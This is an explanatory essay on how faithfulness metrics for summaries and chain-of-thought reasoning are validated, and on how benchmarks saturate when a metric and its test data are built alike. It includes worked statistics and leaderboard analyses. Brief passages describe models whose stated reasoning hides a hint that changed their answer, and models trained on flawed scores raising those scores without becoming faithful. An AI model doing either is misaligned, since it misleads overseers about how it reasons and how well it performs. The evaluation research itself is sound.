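# How benchmarks saturate when a metric and its validation data are built alike: the case of faithfulness benchmarks

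## What faithfulness metrics measure and how they are validated

A language model that summarises a document can add claims that are not in it, and a model that explains its answer can give reasons that did not lead to the answer. Faithfulness metrics are automatic methods for detecting these failures. They include trained classifiers, hallucination detectors, and language models prompted to grade another model's text. The metrics also make mistakes, so researchers test them on benchmarks, which are collections of examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful.

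Developers use these metrics to choose between systems, so a metric that misses one type of error favours the systems that make such errors. The scores also serve as training rewards, as in the summarisers that Kryściński, McCann and colleagues reviewed in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) and in the proposals of *Position* (2026). A model trained on a flawed score can learn to raise its score without becoming more faithful.

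### Two properties with one name

A text has source faithfulness if its source supports every claim in it, whether or not the claims are true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and truth with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is unfaithful even though the games were held there, while "Mars" would be faithful.

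A claim can also lack support in the source without contradicting it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's one-sentence summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues call this an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content from outside the source, whereas an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source. They would tolerate true additions that improve a summary. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 metrics on 11 datasets, however, counts any unsupported factual claim as an error. The two rules differ on few cases in the data of Maynez and colleagues, where over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were also wrong, but a benchmark's labels still depend on which rule its makers chose.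 *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), also uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with world knowledge when a task supplies no complete source, as in writing a news article.

A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which says a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) still quotes this definition and names two ways stated reasoning can be unfaithful. It can give reasons that do not represent the model's true reasoning, or leave out reasons that were causally important.

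Suppose a model answers D to a multiple-choice question. A researcher then adds a note to the prompt suggesting that the answer is B, and the model switches to B. Its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before answering, leads to B without mentioning the note. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this pattern as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain of thought. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention such a note.

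Reasoning can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label the faithfulness of chains of thought from four language models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. The experts judged the reasoning faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong answers and unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct ones. Jacovi and Goldberg would reject such labels, because they hold that a person who reads an explanation can judge only its plausibility, that is, how convincing it is.

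Reference works sometimes treat the two properties as one. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines faithfulness as the number of supported claims in an answer divided by the total number of claims, and recommends the metric for checking whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's output. An answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.8, but this score does not measure how the model arrived at any of the five claims.

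### The main kinds of metric

Textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether one passage follows from another. An entailment metric treats the source as the premise and a claim from the output as the hypothesis. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version in which a language model first splits the response into self-contained claims. A similarity search then finds the most relevant source passage for each claim, and an entailment model estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The hallucination score is one minus the average of these probabilities. Because the score is an average, a response with nine fully supported claims and one invented claim scores only 0.1, close to the score of a clean response.

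Question-answering metrics generate questions from the output, answer them from the source, and compare those answers with the output's claims. One summary in *TRUE* gives a woman's age at death as 87 where the source has 92, and a question about her age would expose the conflict. Of the metrics *TRUE* compared, large entailment models and question-answering methods did best, and a combination of the two did better still.

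Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to tell consistent sentences from inconsistent ones. Kryściński and colleagues built the best-known early one, FactCC. They took sentences from news articles, altered them by rule, and labelled the results inconsistent. The rules swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or inserted a negation. They labelled unaltered sentences and machine paraphrases consistent. This produced just over a million training examples without human labelling.

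A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given the source, the text and an instruction to grade. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* and found a prompted judge the most robust, but it sometimes confused faithfulness with truth. When the source agreed with common knowledge, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source contradicted common knowledge and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%.

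Some detectors use a model's internal states, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word or its activations (the numerical values inside the network while it runs). *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces often don't provide the access these detectors need. For reasoning, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses gradients to compare how strongly an answer depends on the prompt and on the chain of thought.

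Metrics in the remaining family remove or alter reasoning steps and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it, or replaced it with a row of dots. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Each test is meant to rule out one way in which reasoning might be unfaithful, and Lanham and colleagues did not regard any single test as conclusive.

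### How a metric is tested

To validate a metric, a researcher needs labeled examples, the metric's score for each one, and a measure of how well the scores agree with the labels.

The labels usually start from human judgements, but the rules for turning those judgements into "faithful" or "unfaithful" differ. For one set of news summaries, *TRUE* counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts rated it 5 out of 5. For another, three annotators voted on each sentence, and one failed sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. The same summary could receive different labels under the two rules.

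Agreement is sometimes measured as the correlation between metric scores and human ratings. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, compared three entailment scores with human ratings on 51 examples and adopted the best, which had a correlation of 0.304, as its primary metric. This is weak support for the metric, especially because the same 51 examples were used to choose it. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, a central concern of source faithfulness.

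Three measures are common when the labels are binary, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a metric gives each of ten summaries a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and flags any summary scoring above 0.5 as unfaithful.

| Summary | True label | Suspicion score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unfaithful | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | unfaithful | 0.85 | yes |
| 3 | faithful | 0.75 | yes |
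| 4 | unfaithful | 0.65 | yes |
| 5 | faithful | 0.55 | yes |
| 6 | faithful | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | unfaithful | 0.35 | no |
| 8 | faithful | 0.25 | no |
| 9 | faithful | 0.15 | no |
| 10 | faithful | 0.05 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the metric ranks a random unfaithful example as more suspect than a random faithful one. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Four unfaithful and six faithful summaries make 24 pairs. The metric misorders four of them, ranking summary 4 below summary 3, and summary 7 below summaries 3, 5 and 6. It orders the other 20 correctly, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

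Balanced accuracy is the average of the metric's accuracy on each class. The metric flags three of the four unfaithful summaries (0.75) and clears four of the six faithful ones (0.67), which gives 0.71. The averaging matters when one class is much larger than the other. In one of the datasets in *TRUE*, 81.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a metric that labeled every summary consistent would have an ordinary accuracy of 81.6% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

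Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the metric's verdicts for a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class that the metric identifies. For the unfaithful class, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.67. For the faithful class, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/6, so F1 is 0.73. Macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.70.

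Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy and macro F1 depend on the threshold. If the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the metric no longer flags summary 5, and both measures rise to 0.79. At 0.9 it flags only summary 1, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.63 and macro F1 to 0.60. AUROC stays at 0.83 throughout. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark that pairs summaries with minimally edited unfaithful versions, prefers AUROC for this reason. But anyone who uses a metric to block bad outputs has to set a threshold, and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns, with data from *TRUE*, that a high AUROC need not predict accuracy at the chosen threshold.

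### Shared construction

All three measures take the labelled examples as given. Whether a high value means anything depends on where the examples came from.

Suppose a team wants a metric that detects unfaithful summaries. It takes sentences from news articles, replaces one person's name with another from the same article, labels the results unfaithful, and trains a classifier to tell them from the originals. To test the classifier, the team applies the same name-swapping rule to new articles and obtains an AUROC of 0.98. Because the test contains the same kind of error as the training data, the classifier may detect only swapped names. The score doesn't show whether it would catch a summary that reports an accusation as a conviction.

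The metric and the benchmark here were built with the same editing rule, which makes this a case of shared construction. The term applies whenever the same source text, generator, editing rule, labelling rule, labelled example or model is used to build both.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained classifiers on synthetic errors made with the rules of Kryściński and colleagues. They tested the classifiers on more errors of this kind and on model-written summaries labelled by people. Classifiers trained on CNN/Daily Mail news stories were consistently over 90% accurate on synthetic errors, but their balanced accuracy on model-written summaries of such stories was between 72% and 77%. Classifiers trained in the same way for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, also did very well on synthetic errors,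 but reached only 51% to 54% on model-written summaries, where chance is 50%.

Part of the gap may exist because manufactured errors are easier to spot. Goyal and Durrett's count of error types points to a more specific cause. About 60% of the errors that a leading summariser made on XSum introduced material from outside the article. The swapping rule cannot produce such errors because it takes its replacement names from the article itself. On a benchmark built with the same rule, the classifiers would have been well on the way to saturation, where the best metrics score too close to the maximum to be told apart, even though they were close to guessing on real XSum summaries.

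Classifiers that Goyal and Durrett trained on human labels still did poorly on a different dataset. They used 2,000 labelled XSum summaries for training, and the best classifier reached 78.7% on other XSum summaries, but none scored above 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, where the summarisers make different mistakes.

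## Deciding whether a faithfulness benchmark is saturated

Close scores at the top of a leaderboard can mean that the best metrics have little room left to improve on the benchmark, or that they have all stalled at a lower level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the empirical ceiling, the highest score that systems appear able to reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. Any of the top metrics may be good enough if the benchmark is saturated and its labels are sound. If it has stagnated, the top metrics may share a weakness, and a better method could still score higher.

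The definition does not refer to human performance. Systems can score higher than humans and still differ measurably from one another. When they do, the benchmark is useful for comparing them.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues express the first condition as a number between 0 and 1. They compare the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores on a leaderboard, written as fractions, with the noise in the scores. If a system gets a share s of n items right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is roughly how much the score would typically change on a new set of n similar items.

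The benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the true n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues therefore replace n with an effective size of n^0.5, its square root. If s₁ is the highest score and s₅ the fifth highest, the calculation is:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^0.5 )

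R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top score is 99.2% and the fifth is 98.2%. The effective size is 22.4 and the standard error of the gap is 0.034, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call S very high at 0.9 and above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that.

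The formula omits the second condition, that the leaders are near the ceiling. The true ceiling is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which puts the leader of every benchmark at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, although its top systems score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated. A high index means that the leaders' scores are close together, but showing that they are near the true ceiling requires a separate argument.

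### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the evaluation reports of large AI developers. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers modelled all the properties together.

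Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because of the formula: with identical top scores, a benchmark with more items has a smaller standard error and so a lower S. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong labels or leaked test items, were more saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, and the study could not separate the two effects.

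Designers often keep test items private as a safeguard. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that designers should not rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

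The study also provides little direct evidence about faithfulness metrics, since most of its benchmarks test language models rather than the tools that grade them. The most relevant benchmark is FACTS Grounding, which scores how well models limit their answers to what a supplied document supports.

### The index on a faithfulness benchmark

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark for metrics in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They drew examples from 14 existing collections. Each example pairs a document with a statement and is labelled by whether the document supports the statement. They first used a language model to discard statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing identifies "this". They then filtered out statements that copied the document's wording. The remaining 1,749 examples were split almost evenly between the two labels.

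Seo and colleagues tested prompted language models and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained for this task. They then looked for bad labels, corrected those they judged wrong, and moved the examples they judged ambiguous into a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples make up ClearFacts. The table gives macro F1 for the five metrics that ranked highest before the cleaning. The ranking excludes four language models that had helped find the bad labels. The language models in the table were given instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot prompting).

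| Metric | Before cleaning | Rank | ClearFacts | Rank | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |

We can compute the index from these scores if we treat macro F1 as an accuracy, which is an approximation. Before cleaning, the gap between first and fifth is 0.063 and the effective size is √1,749, or 41.8, which gives a standard error of 0.097, an R of 0.65 and an S of 0.66. After cleaning, the gap is 0.048 and the effective size is 39.9, which gives a standard error of 0.083, an R of 0.58 and an S of 0.71. Under Akhtar and colleagues' labels, cleaning moved the collection from moderate to high saturation, even though the cleaned version is the better test.

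Using the full n instead of its square root shrinks the standard errors to 0.015 and 0.013, raises R to 4.2 and 3.7, and lowers both indices to below 0.00001. Setting the effective size to 1, which ignores n, makes both indices 0.99. The same scores can therefore count as almost completely saturated or not saturated at all, depending on the exponent on n, which was chosen to make benchmarks of very different sizes comparable.

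Akhtar and colleagues report a similar sensitivity across their 60 benchmarks. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The index is therefore suited to comparing how saturated several benchmarks are, but not to determining whether two metrics on one benchmark differ.

To check whether the difference between two metrics' scores exceeds sampling noise, a researcher can use the ordinary standard error or, better, a paired bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the benchmark's items, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference each time. Because both metrics grade the same items, an unusually hard sample affects both scores, and much of the noise cancels in the difference.

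Even the ordinary standard error changes how to read MiniCheck's fall from second place to fifth. Before cleaning, MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the two were level. After cleaning, o1 led by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, a clear difference. But MiniCheck finished only 1.7 points behind the third-placed model, with a standard error of about 1.4, so its exact place below o1 means little.

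The models' ranking also depends on the mix of sources. Eleven of the 14 collections come from LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark with a public leaderboard. On those 11, MiniCheck led o1 by 4.3 points before cleaning and 1.3 points after. MiniCheck lost the most ground on CoverBench, whose examples include tables and other structured data. It scored 60.0 there after cleaning, compared with 81.9 for o1.

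The ClearFacts results also show why the best observed score is a poor estimate of the ceiling. The highest zero-shot score in the ranking was 86.0, but o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on the same benchmark when Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt.

### The ceiling that wrong labels set

A benchmark's true ceiling depends partly on how accurate its labels are. Seo and colleagues judged 117 of their 1,749 labels, or 6.7%, to be wrong. A metric that assessed every example correctly would disagree with all 117 and score about 93% accuracy.

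Wrong labels also bring the scores of imperfect metrics closer together. Suppose a share m of the labels is wrong, and a metric misjudges a share e of the examples, with no connection between the two kinds of error. The metric matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected accuracy on the benchmark is

(1 − e)(1 − m) + em = 1 − m − e(1 − 2m).

When m is 6.7%, a metric that is right 90% of the time scores about 85%. A real difference of 5 points between two metrics appears as 4.3 points, because it is multiplied by 1 − 2m, which is about 0.87.

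If a metric's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, it can't be expected to score above 93.3%. Out of 1,000 examples, 67 have wrong labels, so a metric that scores 96% must agree with at least 27 of those wrong labels. A metric can match a few wrong labels by chance. To match many of them while making few mistakes elsewhere, it would have to make the same kinds of errors as the annotators, most likely because it was trained on labels produced by them or by people following the same instructions.

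*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) provides data to test this reasoning. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and had an ensemble of language models relabel them. Where the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two experts examined the example without seeing either verdict. They found labeling errors in 6.2% of the examples from PAWS (paraphrases), 8.1% from VitaminC, 16.9% from the summaries collected by Maynez and colleagues, and 21.2% from BEGIN (dialogue). The error rate over all 640 examples was 13.1%, so a perfect metric would have been 87% accurate on the original labels.

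Nahum and colleagues then scored seven prompted language models and two classifiers on both sets of labels. They had trained the classifiers on other examples from the same four datasets, using the original labels. One classifier started from DeBERTa, a general language model, and the other from a version of DeBERTa already trained on entailment. The last column of the table applies the formula above to each metric's accuracy on the corrected labels.

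| Metric | Accuracy, corrected labels | Accuracy, original labels | Expected on original labels if errors are unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Entailment classifier, trained on the datasets | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa classifier, trained on the datasets | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

For all seven prompted models, the formula comes within 2 points of the accuracy on the original labels. The two trained classifiers scored 9 or 10 points above the formula, so they agreed with the wrong labels far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated to the label errors. The entailment classifier reached the 87% ceiling even though it misjudged 13% of the examples. Correcting the labels also changed the ranking by AUROC. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first, while the DeBERTa classifier fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second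 to eighth.

Even a score well below 100% can be suspicious, depending on how it compares with the share of labels that a careful re-check confirms. That share can differ a great deal between datasets in the same benchmark.

### How the wrong labels were found

Both studies used language models to choose which labels people would re-examine, which affects what we can conclude from their corrections. Seo and colleagues ran four models, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, on every example. At least one model disagreed with the label on 40% of the examples. Three prompted judges then assessed whether the disagreeing model's explanation covered the whole statement, led to the model's verdict, and consisted of sound steps. Only explanations that passed all three checks went to human annotators, which left 344 examples.

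Two of the paper's authors read these examples and the model's explanations, and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. Their first answers agreed in only 52.4% of cases, and a further round of annotation followed to catch slips. In the end they judged that the label was wrong in 117 examples, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

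Checking an example took about four minutes, so the procedure saved a great deal of work, but nobody checked the other 1,405 labels. If all four models shared an annotator's mistake, it went unnoticed. So 6.7% is a minimum for this collection, and the 93% ceiling may be too high. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many doubtful statements and balanced the classes.

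Every correction also moved a label towards the verdict of at least one language model, which raises the scores of language models in general, including those that took no part in the selection. Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of their ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and is likely to share some of their judgements. This may explain part of o1's rise past MiniCheck. The same objection applies to Nahum and colleagues, although their experts did not see the models' answers before deciding.

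To measure the ceiling without this bias, annotators would have to re-check a random sample that includes examples on which every model agrees with the label. The sample need not be very large. If annotators found 13 wrong labels out of 200, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 4% to 11%, which would put the accuracy ceiling between 89% and 96%.

### What the ambiguous examples show

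Some statements have no clearly correct label. One news report in the collection refers to "United", and the statement to be checked calls the team the "Red Devils". A reader who knows this nickname for Manchester United will find the statement supported, but another reader may not. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the ambiguity in GrayFacts to incomplete or indirect information in the document (37.7%) and to vague wording (29.6%). Other cases depend on outside knowledge or on how exactly a number has to match.

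Such examples lower the ceiling further. If a perfect metric agreed with half of the 159 ambiguous labels and none of the 117 wrong ones, its accuracy on the uncleaned collection would be about 89%.

On GrayFacts, MiniCheck scored a macro F1 of 30.9 against the original labels, while o1 scored 9.4. MiniCheck may have learned the conventions annotators use to label doubtful cases. Seo and colleagues suggest that these conventions differ between benchmarks, and a classifier trained for the task has more opportunity to learn them than a model following a general instruction.

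Another possible explanation is how GrayFacts was assembled. An example could be included only if at least one of the four language models had disagreed with the example's label and argued well for its own verdict. This almost guarantees that models that reason like those four will score badly. MiniCheck is a different kind of system, so the selection lowers its score less, even if it hasn't learned annotators' conventions.

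MiniCheck's macro F1 on GrayFacts is below 33, the lowest score a coin toss would be expected to get on any mix of labels. A metric that had thoroughly learned the annotators' habits should have scored higher.

A stricter threshold for "supported" seems to account for a good part of MiniCheck's lead. Summed across the types of ambiguity, Seo and colleagues' results show that o1 labeled 86% of the GrayFacts statements supported, compared with 56% for MiniCheck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model with no special training, also labeled 56% supported, and its macro F1 of 26.7 was close to MiniCheck's. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 dropped to 60%, so prompting, like training, can make a model stricter. Ambiguous examples chosen without the help of any model would be a fairer test of whether MiniCheck had learned anything more specific than strictness.

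### The top of LLM-AggreFact

The top scores on LLM-AggreFact are close together. The benchmark contains 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, and its headline score is the plain average of the balanced accuracy on each dataset. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced the public ranking with a version of MiniCheck in first place. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 77.4 for that classifier and 78.1 for a model with a seventh as many parameters. By 15 November 2026 the leading score was 79.5, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson also tested their own system, which combines the answers of three models.

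| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 | 91.6 |
| GauntletScore (its developers' own result) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 90.6 |

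The first five rows are the leaderboard's top five. Their scores span one point, which gives an index of 0.95, or very high saturation. The index is almost 0 when the formula uses all 29,320 claims. Neither figure reflects how the benchmark is scored, because each dataset counts for an eleventh of the average, though one supplies more than half the claims and another only 358. The small datasets therefore add more noise to the average than the total number of claims suggests.

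Hobbs and Hinson estimated the noise by resampling claims within each dataset. Their system averaged 79.51, with a 95% interval from 78.47 to 80.53 and a standard error of about half a point. If the other systems' scores are equally uncertain, the one-point gap between first and fifth is about 1.3 times its standard error, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A paired comparison might distinguish some of the systems, but the published averages do not, so the leaderboard meets the first condition for saturation.

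Systems with equal average scores can still perform differently on particular kinds of claims. GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max are level overall, but GauntletScore is almost 9 points ahead on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and 5 points behind on WiCE, which tests claims from Wikipedia. Without AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max would lead by 0.8 points. Hobbs and Hinson also compared their system with one of its three component models on 2,992 claims. The two were statistically tied in balanced accuracy, but the combined system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Both differences were statistically significant. Someone who mainly needs to catch unsupported claims would therefore choose the single model, but could not tell this from balanced accuracy alone.

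It is less clear whether the leaders are near the ceiling. All of them score about 60 on ExpertQA, where chance is 50, and about 90 on REVEAL. The metrics may share a weakness on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, or the labels may be lowering the scores. LLM-AggreFact describes all its datasets as labelled by expert annotators, but when Seo and colleagues sampled 100 ExpertQA statements, their filter rejected 63 as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Of 50 filtered ExpertQA examples labelled unsupported, no more than 29 kept that label after cleaning. Balanced accuracy gives the unsupported class half the weight, so labelling mistakes concentrated in that class can lower scores considerably even when they are a small share of all labels.

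After the filtering and cleaning, MiniCheck had a macro F1 score of 78.8 on ExpertQA and o1 had 83.8. These scores are based on fewer than 100 selected examples and are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures. But they suggest that much of the gap between 60 and 100 on ExpertQA comes from the statements and their labels, and that a metric could improve considerably without a matching rise in its leaderboard score.

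## What a metric and its benchmark can share, and how sharing raises the score

Building a metric and its benchmark alike can also saturate the benchmark. A small statistical model shows how this raises scores and makes strong and weak metrics hard to tell apart.

### A model with two cues

Suppose a metric uses two cues to decide whether a text is unfaithful. One reflects real errors, such as a claim the source does not support. The other is a construction artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the benchmark's makers produced the examples. For example, if they made unfaithful summaries by inserting a phrase into faithful ones, the unfaithful summaries would be longer, and length would be an artefact.

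Within each class, we assume the two cues are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Faithful texts average 0 on both cues. Unfaithful texts average f on the real cue and c on the artefact. So f measures how well the metric detects real errors, and c measures how strongly the artefact predicts the label.

The score that best separates the classes weights each cue by its separation:

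score = f × (real cue) + c × (artefact)

This score averages 0 for faithful texts and f² + c² for unfaithful ones, with a variance of f² + c² in both classes. The difference between the scores of a random unfaithful text and a random faithful one averages f² + c² and has a variance of 2(f² + c²). AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ( (f² + c²) / √(2(f² + c²)) ) = Φ( √(f² + c²) / √2 )

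where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies this to three metrics on a benchmark with a strong artefact, c = 2.5.

| Separation on the real cue (f) | AUROC with the artefact | AUROC if all texts have the same length | AUROC if length varies but is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 0.972 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

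When all texts have the same length, only the real cue affects the ranking. The last column is closer to ordinary use, where texts differ in length for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If a metric keeps the weights it learned on the benchmark, these differences add noise to its score, and its AUROC falls to Φ(f² / √(2(f² + c²))).

The artefact narrows the gap between the scores because the squares of the separations add. Doubling f from 0.5 to 1 raises the combined separation, √(f² + c²), only from 2.55 to 2.69. On a benchmark of 500 texts, half of them unfaithful, the AUROCs of these two metrics have standard errors of about 0.007 and 0.006. If two teams each tested one metric on their own sample of this size, the expected AUROC gap of 0.007 would be smaller than its standard error of 0.009.

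Testing both metrics on the same 500 texts reduces the standard error of the gap between their scores, because the artefact's random variation affects both. If the metrics' errors on the real cue are independent, the standard error falls to about 0.004, but a test at the 5% level would still miss the difference about half the time. Without the artefact, the gap would be 0.12, nearly four times its standard error even on separate samples.

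An artefact can also reverse a ranking. A metric with f = 1 that ignores the artefact scores 0.76, while a metric that detects no real errors but uses the artefact scores 0.96. Shared construction makes this more likely, because a metric trained on examples built like the benchmark's learns to rely on the artefact. Real cues are seldom independent or exactly normally distributed, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size on an actual benchmark.

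### The same editing rule

FactCC, the 2019 classifier, was trained on errors made by editing rules. Each training claim started as a single sentence from a CNN/Daily Mail story, according to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021). FactCC's developers paraphrased sentences by translating them into French, German or Chinese and back, as *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes. A faithful training example was therefore a copy or close paraphrase of one source sentence, and an unfaithful one was usually a near copy with a single alteration. A classifier could learn to do well on these examples by finding the closest source sentence and looking for a word that did not match.

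That skill had some value on real summaries. Kryściński and colleagues reported that FactCC substantially outperformed classifiers trained on standard entailment and fact-checking datasets when they applied it to summaries from several models. But their human-labelled test set was small. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) counts 503 summaries in it, of which only 62 were inconsistent. If a metric caught 70% of the inconsistent summaries and correctly passed 75% of the consistent ones, its balanced accuracy would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way.

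*Falsesum* (2022) reports that FactCC does well only on easier test cases, in which summaries that copy the source tend to be consistent and heavily rewritten ones tend not to be. A classifier that flags any departure from the source's wording will do well on such cases, even if it cannot tell an accurate paraphrase from a false one. This fits the near-chance results that Goyal and Durrett got with the same kind of training data on XSum, where the summaries copy little.

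Reusing an editing rule for testing is practical because researchers know the right correction for each error they introduce and can score a model automatically. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* describes a model that repairs wrong names and other entities in summaries. The model's developers made 3,000 test examples with the same method and the same ratio of corrupted to correct summaries as the training data, and scored the model on them automatically. They also tested it on the 503 real summaries, but those had no reference corrections, so people had to check the output by hand.

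*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) shows that training on one kind of error can transfer poorly to another. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a language model on 7,000 examples whose unsupported claims were made by inserting errors into summary sentences. The model did worse than chance on examples whose claims were unsupported because the document lacked a necessary piece of evidence. A test set of inserted errors would not have revealed this weakness.

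### The same labelled examples

Developers can also train a metric on the labelled collection later used to test it. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, makes a hallucination detector called HHEM. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, say that Vectara trained version 2.1 on the training portion of RAGTruth, a set of model responses in which people marked unsupported passages. Tamber, Bao and colleagues then tested it on RAGTruth summaries.

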